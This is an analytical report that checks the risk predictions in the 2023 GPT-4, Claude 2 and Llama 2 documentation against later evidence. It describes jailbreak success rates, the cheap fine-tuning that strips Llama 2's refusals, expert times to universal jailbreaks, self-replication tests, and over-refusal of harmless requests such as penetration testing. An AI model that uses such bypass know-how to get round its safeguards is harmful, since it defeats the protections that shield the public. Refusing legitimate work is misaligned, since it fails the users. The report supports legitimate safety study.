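# The risks that GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 documentation predicted, checked against what happened

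## What the three documents of 2023 predicted, and how a prediction is scored

GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 are large language models. Developers train these computer programs to predict the next word in very large collections of text, then train them further to follow instructions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 2 a week later. People used GPT-4 and Claude 2 through online services that the developers could monitor for misuse, whereas Meta let the public download Llama 2 and run it on their own computers.

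Each developer also published an account of its model's tests and risks. Some passages described the model as it was then, while others warned of forged news, lost jobs and errors that users would stop noticing. These warnings can now be checked against court records, misuse reports, controlled experiments and official statistics from three years of use.

### What a system card is

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* traces the form, in a footnote, to the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and the system card, which a team at Meta described in 2022. The newer name signals a wider scope, and OpenAI often wrote about GPT-4's usage rules, access controls and abuse monitoring as well as the model itself.

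Anthropic kept the older name, "model card". Its *Model reporting and information sharing* lists the usual contents of a card as a model's intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance. In the same statement, the company promised a card with every future release. Each developer decided how much to include, and the documents differ so much in length and aim that any comparison has to begin with how each one came about.

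### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts. More than 50 took part in red teaming, a structured attempt to find harmful behaviour in a model by acting as an adversary or a domain expert. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI worked in rounds, starting from a guess about where the danger was greatest, testing that area, adding safeguards and testing again. Its own staff ran adversarial tests on the release version on 10 March 2023, days before launch.

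OpenAI chose the outside experts for their research or experience in the risk areas. Most had higher degrees or industry careers, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI acknowledged this bias and said its recruiting had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Such a panel could easily miss harm that builds up slowly in private conversations between one user and a chatbot, because that harm has no obvious specialist, as weapons and propaganda do.

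Alongside the experts' work, OpenAI built automatic tests for content that broke its rules, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm or crime. It fed the model prompts designed to draw out such content, then used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human analysis to measure how often the content appeared. The card therefore has numbers for rule-breaking content, and it also has them for hallucination (false or invented content that a model presents as fact). For most of the other risks, including weapons and influence operations, it has expert judgement and examples that OpenAI itself described as cherry-picked, which can show that a behaviour was possible but not how common it was.

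Most of the examples come in pairs because OpenAI tested two versions of the model. GPT-4-early followed instructions but had few safeguards, and GPT-4-launch is the version OpenAI released to the public. To turn the early version into the later one, OpenAI had people demonstrate how the model should respond and rank several of its outputs by quality. It used the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how much a reviewer would like an answer, and then adjusted GPT-4 towards answers with higher predicted scores.

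OpenAI also used GPT-4 itself to produce a reward signal, giving a copy of the model a written rubric and having it sort each answer into classes, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests. It also rewarded helpful answers to requests known to be safe, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

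When OpenAI wrote about the risks of GPT-4, it often meant GPT-4-early, because the dangers were easiest to see in the version with the fewest safeguards. Quotations from the card therefore need to identify the version they describe. A frightening answer from GPT-4-early is poor evidence of what an ordinary customer could get in March 2023, but it becomes relevant if a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give content its developer trained it to refuse, restores the old behaviour.

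OpenAI excluded image input and custom fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on their own data, from the card's scope. In the conclusion, it noted that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour and that abilities from the original training remain latent even when the model refuses to use them. But it reported no test of what customers could do with fine-tuning.

The PDF has also changed since release. The copy on OpenAI's site now has a passage about DALLE-3, the company's image generator. According to the passage, users could sometimes get images by making requests in Morse code that GPT-4 refused in English. OpenAI thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for first making the behaviour public. DALLE-3 came out only in the autumn of 2023, so OpenAI must have added the passage after the PDF's release. The passage describes behaviour people had already seen, so it doesn't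 count as a forecast.

### How Meta and Anthropic tested theirs

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is Meta's technical paper on how to build and fine-tune a language model, with a chapter on safety, a section on limitations and a model card in the appendix. Meta counted over 350 people among its red teamers, about seven times OpenAI's figure, though head counts are a poor measure of how deeply a model was tested. The model came in several sizes, which developers measure in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program. Touvron and colleagues held back the 34-billion-parameter size because they had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

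Touvron and colleagues also had human raters judge how Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version, and competing models answered about 2,000 adversarial prompts, some of them single requests and others conversations of several turns. They acknowledged that the prompt set was limited, that raters disagree about what counts as a violation, and that the content standards probably favoured Meta's own model. All testing up to release was in English. They wrote that it "could not" cover every scenario, and told developers to run their own safety tests before putting the model into any product.

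That last instruction leaves much of the prediction to other people, and the way Llama 2 was released makes anyone's predictions harder to check afterwards. A threat report is a provider's published account of misuse that it detected and stopped on its own service. Such reports can record abuse of GPT-4 or Claude, but they will not cover a copy of Llama 2 running on a private machine. A lack of recorded abuse is therefore weaker evidence that no abuse occurred for Llama 2 than for the other two models.

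In its launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), Anthropic described an internal red-teaming evaluation that scores its models on a large set of harmful prompts. The scoring is automated, and staff regularly check the results by hand. On this measure, Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. The announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so a reader cannot tell whether harmful answers fell from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Anthropic added that no model is immune from jailbreaks, and advised against using AI assistants where physical or mental health and well-being are involved.

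Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, which covers the follow-up to Claude 2, discusses long documents and honesty but not misuse. Anthropic tested the model on 150 open-ended factual questions, many so obscure that Anthropic did not expect a correct answer, and scored false statements differently from admissions of uncertainty. Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2.0 to decline to answer when it might otherwise have said something false. It also gave 30% fewer incorrect answers to questions about a supplied document.

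The original Claude 2 model card is separate from these two documents, and the discussion of Claude 2 below does not draw on it. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a profile published the same month by a company that assesses AI systems, quotes the card's statements that the training data ended in early 2023 and that roughly 10 percent of it was non-English. The nine kinds of risk in the profile are Credo AI's own analysis, not Anthropic's.

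Anthropic also wrote about particular risks outside the launch announcement. Its *Identifiers of AI-generated material* describes how the company gathered people's attempts to draw misinformation out of its models and used the results to make the models less susceptible. A separate Anthropic post, published after the White House commitments of 21 July 2023, covers a red-teaming project on biological risks. A subject's absence from the announcement is therefore weak evidence that the company had overlooked it. Still, many customers would have read the announcement, and it left out known problems. TIME reported a week after the launch that Claude 2 still showed stereotype bias and made things up.

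### The predictions side by side

The rows of the table are the twelve categories of risk that OpenAI explored. The Claude 2 column is based on Anthropic's launch announcement and the Claude 2.1 appendix. "No statement" means that neither text covers the subject, though the original model card may. The Llama 2 column is based on the opening chapters of Meta's paper, up to the start of the chapter on fine-tuning. A dash means that those chapters don't cover the subject, though the later chapters on safety and limitations may.

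| Risk | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Invents facts. The danger may grow as models become more truthful, because users come to trust them | Version 2.1 states fewer falsehoods and more often admits uncertainty | Training gave extra weight to the most factual sources, to dampen hallucinations |
| Harmful content | The early version could give self-harm advice, hate speech and help in planning attacks. The launch version is much safer, but jailbreaks still work | Twice as good as Claude 1.3 at harmless responses. No model is immune from jailbreaks | Raters judged answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Testing could not cover every scenario |
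| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Reinforces stereotypes and serves speakers of some languages less well. Wide use could lock in worldviews | No statement | Testing was in English only |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Can rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. Could cast doubt on the whole information environment | No statement | – |
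| Conventional and unconventional weapons | Shortens research for people without scientific training, but is not enough on its own. Often vague or wrong on multi-step instructions | No statement | – |
| Privacy | Could help to identify individuals when combined with outside data | No statement | Meta tried to remove data from sites with much personal information |
| Cybersecurity | Drafts phishing messages and explains some flaws in code. Poor at building working attacks. Could lower the cost of some steps | No statement | – |
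| Risky emergent behaviours | Ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources in preliminary tests. More advanced systems might manage it | No statement | Reports that tool use emerged in the model, as a research finding |
| Interactions with other systems | With added tools, found purchasable alternatives to a chemical. Many institutions relying on one model could make correlated decisions | No statement | – |
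| Economic impacts | May automate some jobs, lower wages, increase inequality and entrench existing firms | No statement | – |
| Acceleration | Racing between developers could lower safety standards. Demand for rival products in other countries is the likeliest international effect | No statement | Hopes that openness will help others to improve safety |
| Overreliance | Users may stop checking, miss errors and lose skills. Likely to increase with the model's capability and reach | Advises against use where physical or mental health is involved | – |

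The categories overlap, as OpenAI pointed out. If a model invents a court case and a lawyer cites it in a filing without reading it, the incident involves both hallucination and overreliance. OpenAI's twelve categories also omit some subjects, such as environmental impact. Touvron and colleagues estimated that Llama 2's initial training emitted 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which they said Meta had offset in full.

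Most of the predictions scored here are OpenAI's, because OpenAI made the most. This could easily make the comparison unfair. A developer that predicts very little has little chance of overstating a risk, and a long list of things that "could" happen will usually include something that later does. Credit has to depend on how specific a statement was, and omitting a risk can count against a developer only where the full text confirms the omission.

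### Present claims, forward claims and the five verdicts

The table contains two kinds of claims, which need different evidence. A present claim is about what the released model could or could not do at the time, such as the claim that GPT-4 performed poorly at building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The evidence for or against that claim comes from tests of GPT-4, preferably by people outside OpenAI. A forward claim is about what would happen with wide use or with later models. For example, OpenAI wrote that growing comfort with the system could hinder the development of new skills or cause people to lose existing ones. No test in March 2023 could have settled that, because it concerns how people would change over years of use.

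Many sentences in the GPT-4 card contain both a claim about the present and a worry about the future. For example, OpenAI found that experts completed research on weapons faster with GPT-4 than with traditional search tools, in some cases by several hours. It worried that untrained people would come closer to building a weapon, and noted that its red team had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model that way. A later trial could confirm that the model saves time and still find that it doesn't improve anyone's ability to do the laboratory work.

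Forecasters usually score predictions by attaching a probability to each and comparing it with the outcome. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. OpenAI attached no probabilities to its warnings. It hired forecasters with strong track records to study acceleration, but published only the direction of their answers, which was that a further six-month delay and a quieter launch would each reduce racing. Any verdict on the warnings therefore has to be a judgement in words, with reasons that readers can check.

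Each claim receives one of five verdicts. A claim is borne out when the predicted harm, ability or limit appeared in roughly the form and scale a reader would expect from the wording. It is overstated when the risk proved clearly smaller, rarer or slower to arrive, and understated when the risk proved larger or came sooner. "Overstated" and "understated" always refer to the risk. If a developer wrote that a model could not do something dangerous and it turned out that it could, the developer understated the risk, even though one might ordinarily say that it overstated the model's limits.

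A harm is scored "missing" if it appeared in use but had no real place in the 2023 documents. A passing mention may not be enough to avoid this verdict. For example, OpenAI mentioned sycophancy in a single footnote, describing it as repeating back the answer a user prefers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The footnote counts as a real place only if someone could have acted on it.

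A claim is not testable when it cannot be settled with the available evidence, either because its wording fits any outcome or because the necessary facts are unavailable. The forecasters' view about a six-month delay is not testable for the second reason, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited until September.

The predictions under all five headings are hard to score because they use the word "could". Taken literally, such a prediction is true if the harm happens once anywhere, and almost nothing can prove it false. But a developer who gives a risk a chapter is also telling readers that it deserves attention, so a fair score depends on whether the harm became common or serious enough to justify that attention.

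### Prevented harms and stronger models

A warning can prompt the safeguard that keeps it from coming true. OpenAI's testers asked GPT-4-early for a detailed workflow for laundering money without detection. It answered, OpenAI trained the behaviour away, and GPT-4-launch declined the same request. If investigators had later found few money launderers using GPT-4, the low count alone would not have shown whether the warning was exaggerated or the refusals worked. Jailbreaks, models with weaker protections, and experiments in which researchers switch the refusals off can sometimes help settle the question, because they provide evidence of what happens when the safeguard is absent or broken. Protections outside the developer's control also make predictions harder to score. OpenAI observed that anyone building an unconventional weapon also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export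 controls and licences make hard to obtain.

The other difficulty is that harms recorded in later years usually involve stronger models than the one described. If an attacker in 2026 uses a current model to break into a network, that does not refute a statement that GPT-4 performed poorly at the same task in 2023. The break-in may well be relevant to a claim about the future, if the developer's wording also covered later models. OpenAI's discussion of jobs, for example, refers to automation by "GPT-4 or subsequent models".

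Even on launch day, the model in use differed from the one described. OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, test GPT-4 for self-replication, but the Center worked with earlier versions and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI disclosed that the final version had a longer context length (it could take in more text at once) and solved problems better in some cases, and that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses the Center had found. The finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself therefore strictly applies only to the earlier versions. OpenAI itself said that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version.

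### A worked example: banks that consult the same model

One of the card's more unusual predictions, in the section on interactions with other systems, concerns banks. OpenAI wrote that if several banks rely on GPT-4 at the same time to inform their thinking about risks in the wider economy, they may unintentionally correlate their decisions and "create systemic risks that did not previously exist". Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the whole financial system. OpenAI used banks as an example of a risk that applies to any independent decision-makers who take advice from models with similar outputs.

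This is a forward claim that depends on four conditions. Several banks must use the same model for the same kind of question. The model must give them similar answers. The banks must act on those answers, making their decisions more alike than they would otherwise be. That similarity must then make the system more fragile. OpenAI reported no experiment on any of these steps, although elsewhere in the card it described a mechanism for the second. It noted that ChatGPT shows one response to each query, so a widely used model can favour incumbents when its outputs vary little. With the temperature, the setting that controls how random an answer is, at zero, GPT-4 has a single answer to the question of the best bagel place in New York. Banks that asked it the same question about interest rates could likewise all get the same answer.

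Simple arithmetic shows why similarity can be dangerous even if the advice is good. Take n banks whose losses each have variance σ², a measure of how widely they swing, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average loss across the system is

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

With ten banks and no correlation, this comes to 0.1σ². If ρ rises to 0.5, it comes to 0.55σ², five and a half times as much, although no single bank has become riskier. A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong. The model's advice might even make each bank somewhat safer while making the group more likely to fail together.

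Banks made similar choices long before 2023 because they read the same economic forecasts and answer to the same rules, so similar choices alone would not confirm the prediction. A convincing study would start from records of which banks used which model, for what decisions, and from what date. It would then measure how similar the banks' exposures were before and after adoption, and compare users of a shared model with banks that used a different one or none. If similarity rose only among users of the shared model, that would strongly support the third condition in the chain. An even sharper test would check whether banks using the same model shift their positions in the same direction soon after the provider updates it. Confirming the prediction would also require evidence of fragility, such as a stress test in which the more similar banks suffered larger joint losses.

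A cheaper experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could describe invented banks to the same model, ask about the same economic threat many times, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread among human risk officers. High agreement would support the claim that outputs are correlated, but it wouldn't show whether any real bank acts on them. The results could also contradict the claim. Each bank adds its own data and instructions, and staff may treat the model's view as one opinion among several, so a shared model might leave decisions as varied as before.

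Both general difficulties apply here, one of them only weakly. A regulator who took the warning seriously could prevent the outcome by pushing banks to use different suppliers. The arrival of stronger models matters less than usual, because the risk comes from banks sharing a model and hardly depends on how capable that model is. OpenAI wrote of "widely-deployed models like GPT-4", so evidence from a successor would count.

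The provisional verdict is "not testable". OpenAI says only that "if" banks rely on the model, they "may" correlate their decisions, so years without a crisis would not contradict the prediction. The banks hold the records that could confirm it, such as internal risk papers and the questions staff put to a model. Outside researchers can seldom get these records, though supervisors can demand them. The verdict is based on the prediction's wording and the limited access to evidence. It does not indicate whether a central bank, regulator or academic team has already observed such convergence. A regulator's warning that banks might converge would only repeat the prediction. Measuring more convergence among banks that share a model than their rules and common sources explain would be enough to replace the verdict.

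## Jailbreaks: repeated attack tests after release

All three developers expected people to get past their safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the work of people who had tried to break it, but wrote that this "does not fully solve" the problem of jailbreaks. It called its safeguards "brittle in some cases" and printed two jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-4-launch. Anthropic wrote only that no model is immune to jailbreaks. Meta was the most hopeful. It had made Llama 2-Chat harder to break over several rounds of red teaming, and thought the model's robustness would "likely continue to improve" with further rounds.

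Jailbreaks can still work even if they take more effort than before. If an expert needs seven hours to defeat a safeguard, it is still breakable, but most people who try for ten minutes will fail.

### What Meta's γ measured

Meta's optimism came from a simple measure of how quickly its testers found failures. Touvron and colleagues defined it as the average number of prompts, per person per hour, that drew a rule-breaking response:

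γ = V / (n × t),

where V is the number of violating prompts found, n the number of testers and t the hours each of them worked. If ten testers work for four hours and find 18 such prompts, γ is 18/40, or 0.45. Meta called γ the model's robustness, although a lower value means a more robust model.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, γ, the average number of violating prompts each tester found per hour, fell from 1.8 to 0.45, or from one about every 33 minutes to one about every two hours and 13 minutes. Meta also retested prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and each new candidate model resisted 90% of them on average.

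The value of γ gives a rough forecast for outsiders who resemble Meta's testers. If they find violating prompts at random and at a steady average rate, the chance that one person finds at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−γt). The drop in γ from 1.8 to 0.45 cuts the chance of success in one hour from 83% to 36%. At the lower value, however, a person who tries for eight hours still has a 97% chance, and a thousand people who each try for an hour should find about 450 violating prompts between them.

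Real attackers also differ from Meta's testers in ways that γ does not capture. They share what they find, so others can copy a prompt that took two hours to write. They can automate the search. They may want only one dangerous answer, whereas γ counts a mildly unsafe answer the same as a severe one. Meta also used the testers' findings to train the next version, so part of the fall in γ may reflect training against those particular testers' attacks. γ can still help compare one internal version with the next, but it does not measure how well a model withstands outside attacks.

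### Outside attacks on the 2023 models

That test came in July 2023, the month Claude 2 and Llama 2 appeared. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with an automated attack on 388 harmful requests. They counted a request as successful if any of several variants of the attack led the model to try to comply. They had direct access to Llama 2-Chat and tested a single attack on it, using 100 requests that they had not used to develop the attack.

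*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, testing 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model tried to comply with, first without an attack and then under the most successful attack.

| Model | Zou and colleagues, no attack | Zou and colleagues, attack | Mazeika and colleagues, no attack | Mazeika and colleagues, strongest attack |
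|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 46.9 | about 21 | 54.8 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | about 2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | – | 84 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | – | – | 2.8 | 37.5 |

The exact percentages are uncertain. Zou and colleagues give 53.6% for GPT-4 in their text and 46.9% in their results table. For the smallest Llama 2-Chat, they report 84%, while Mazeika and colleagues report 32.5%. The two teams used different requests and judged the answers differently, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answer examined could alone change a success rate by up to 30%. The rise from 46.9% to 54.8% is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4 became weaker. Both teams also counted an attempt to comply as a success even if the instructions were wrong, so the rates measure how often refusals failed. They don't measure how much help an attacker received or how often anyone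 committed a real crime with a jailbroken model.

Claude 2 resisted attacks best in both tests. Zou and colleagues suggested that part of its lead may have come from how they developed their attack. They used an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may have made the attack better suited to OpenAI's models. But Claude 2 also resisted the other methods that Mazeika and colleagues tried. Their highest success rate was 12.1% on the first Claude and 4.8% on Claude 2, which is consistent with the twofold improvement that Anthropic had reported.

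Later tests matched OpenAI's equivalent statistic, an 82% reduction in disallowed answers compared with GPT-3.5, less closely. Zou and colleagues found that, without any attack, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of their requests and GPT-3.5 with only 1.8%. On the 200 most conventional requests in *HarmBench*, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rate of 10.0%, compared with 16.5% for GPT-3.5, a reduction of 39%. The 82% may well be right for OpenAI's own set of difficult prompts, but a customer could not have relied on it for other prompts.

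The models did worst on the requests that mattered most, those whose answers are hard to find online. Mazeika and colleagues included 100 requests that came with specific background material. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of these, with a ten-minute limit, and found none. The same kind of search found answers to half of a sample from Zou and colleagues' published set. On the requests with background material, the highest attack success rates were 74.7% for GPT-4, 68.0% for the largest Llama 2-Chat and 10.6% for Claude 2.

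Developers could block the jailbreaks they knew about. Handwritten jailbreaks already in circulation worked on 11.3% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and on only 2.6% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. But the highest success rate for any method, achieved by generating new jailbreaks, rose slightly, from 54.8% to 58.5%.

OpenAI and Anthropic correctly predicted that jailbreaks would persist. OpenAI deserves more credit because the word "brittle" prepared readers for safeguards that failed on about half of the harmful requests in a determined test, although "does not fully solve" might suggest that only a small problem remained. Anthropic's prediction was easier to confirm, since a single successful jailbreak of any model would have been enough.

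### Removing Llama 2's safety training

Anyone could also retrain Llama 2 to refuse less, instead of trying to get past its safeguards, because Meta had published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In October 2023, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported doing this with a low-cost form of fine-tuning. The retrained 7B and 70B models refused none of a set of harmful requests, whereas the original models still refused 35–55% of them under a jailbreak. Refusals also fell on questions about copyrighted material, which the retraining had not covered.

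*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing a model's safety training took hundreds of hours on a graphics processor in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For Llama 3, Meta's successor to Llama 2, it took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 on the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Once one person has done this, others with a copy of the model can reuse the result immediately.

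Open models still had this weakness in 2026. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples raised attack success above 70% on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the success rate reached between 72% and 79%.

Meta's paper did not warn, in its sections on limitations and release strategy, that a user could undo the model's safety tuning. Those sections acknowledged that people could use the model for misinformation, bioterrorism or cybercrime, but said Meta had tuned it to avoid such topics and to "diminish any capabilities" it might have offered for them. They also pointed to a licence, an acceptable use policy and a guide for developers. The verdict is "understated" because Meta presented the tuning as protection, although a hostile user could remove it for very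 little money.

There is a case for being more lenient, because Meta also released a pretrained version of Llama 2 without the safety training and told its users to be particularly cautious. Someone who wanted a model without refusals could have started with that version, so the altered chat model added less danger than its 0.0% refusal rate suggests. It still added some, because Meta had already done the expensive work of making the chat version useful in conversation.

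Meta had also argued that openness would help others make models safer, and *HarmBench* provides some evidence for this. Mazeika and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, against automated attacks for 16 hours on eight processors. One attack then succeeded on 5.9% of test requests, compared with 31.8% for the smallest Llama 2-Chat. Another attack still succeeded on 60.8% of requests, and this kind of defence only works if users leave it in place.

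### The cost of breaking current safeguards

Models that stay on their developers' servers have instead become harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models and works with their developers to strengthen the safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of results. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it rose from minutes to several hours.

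Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, gave more of the underlying times in a talk that month. As Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported, some models went from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. The improvement was uneven:

- A jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours in one comparison, while other harmful content took ten minutes.
- The latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, and those from others about five hours.
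- Models with open weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

These times and the inverse of γ both measure effort per success, but they aren't interchangeable. Meta's testers needed about two hours to find one prompt that produced any violating answer. The institute's experts were looking for a technique that would work across many requests, which is harder to find and far more useful to an attacker. The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of models in an area where developers had concentrated their efforts. It is good evidence that a determined developer can make jailbreaks take longer to find, but it would be wrong to apply it to every model or every kind of harm.

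Both sets of tests support Meta's forecast that more work on safeguards would make models more robust. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were no more robust than smaller ones. Davies found that differences in general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributed the gains to companies' investment in protecting against certain kinds of misuse. The forecast has therefore held for closed models in the areas their developers chose to defend. However, Meta made it about a model that anyone could download, and the improvement offers much less protection there.

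By 2026, developers were planning for jailbreaks they could not prevent. When Anthropic returned its model Claude Fable 5 to general use, it published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks and invited outside researchers to report any they found. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A technique scores zero for ease of obtaining if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential.

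Because a jailbreak's severity is judged against existing tools, it can change over time. Anthropic used the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been dangerous. Today any scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Conversely, if a model can do things that no other tool can, even a rare failure of its safeguards becomes serious. OpenAI anticipated this in 2023, when it wrote that more capable models would need extremely reliable safeguards, backed by usage rules and monitoring. For Fable 5, Anthropic combines safety training with classifiers, access controls and monitoring. Its post shows that it expected jailbreaks to continue, but not that they had become harder to achieve, because it gives no figure for how long an expert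 needs to break these safeguards.

Stricter safeguards also affect legitimate users. Anthropic set its classifiers to block a wider range of borderline requests than for earlier models, and accepted that they would refuse more harmless ones. It expected that, for the time being, it would also block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta estimated that Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. On 210 harmless prompts that they had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, the rate was "much larger", and they warned that users might find the model overly cautious. An outside test made up of such prompts could check the second finding but not the 0.05% estimate. Checking that estimate would require a very large sample of everyday requests,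 because even 10,000 of them should produce only about five false refusals.

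## Chemical and biological weapons: controlled trials with people

The danger of a jailbroken model depends on how much its answers help the person who gets them. Researchers call this help "uplift" and define it as how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with other tools, such as a search engine. They measure it by giving some people a model and others only the internet. The trials described here all concern biology, so they are only indirect evidence about the chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons that OpenAI also studied.

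### What the developers predicted

OpenAI wrote that access to GPT-4 was "an insufficient condition for proliferation", meaning the spread of these four kinds of weapon. It still saw a danger because GPT-4 had saved its red teamers hours of research, and it expected people without formal scientific training to benefit most. The red teamers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, and it repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. OpenAI mentioned only in a footnote that language models could also contribute to conventional weapons, such as small arms, and that is too little to score.

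Touvron and colleagues at Meta called their findings on weapons marginal and said they had mitigated the risks. The mitigation was weak, since outsiders cheaply removed Llama 2's safety training within months of its release.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without the monitoring that protects the public service. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work and enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought both effects were "likely small today" but growing fast, and worried that the risks could become real in two to three years.

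The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further a day earlier, before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said that some steps in causing biological harm depend on expertise that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that models could already fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, to between July 2025 and July 2026, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them unless adequate guardrails were in place.

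### How an uplift trial works

The researchers first assign participants at random, so that skill and motivation should be similar in the two groups on average. The control group can use the internet, because an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine. Everyone then attempts the same tasks, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. If a proportion p₁ of the model group succeeds and p₀ of the control group does, the uplift is the ratio

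RR = p₁ / p₀.

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

Chance also produces gaps between groups. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. They conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed without a model and 10 of 100 succeed with one. The success rate has doubled, but the result is not significant, because chance alone produces a gap of that size fairly often.

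A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Power is low when there are few participants or few successes, and trials of weapons tasks tend to have both. They have few participants because the work is expensive and each participant learns something about making a weapon, and few successes because the tasks are hard. If a trial with low power finds no significant difference, that does not show that the model is harmless.

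### The trials of 2023 models

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the first large trial on GPT-4, which OpenAI ran with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists in that half got a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students got the ordinary one. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company, wrote five research tasks that covered an attack from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

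With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made, a standard precaution because running more tests produces more chance findings. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. OpenAI summarized the results as "at most a mild uplift", which is a fair reading of a trial that could detect only very large effects.

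The trial's results contradict the system card's claim that GPT-4 saves time. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster than those without it. Each task took only about 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could not have shown a saving of several hours, but it could have shown a smaller one. The red teamers behind the original claim had picked their own questions and knew which tool they were using. OpenAI had called the time saved a key driver of risk, and on that point it overstated what GPT-4 could do.

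The trial also did not support its claim that untrained people would benefit most, but it could not test that claim because the two groups used different models. The biologists gained more than the students. However, the students had the version that refused dangerous requests, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

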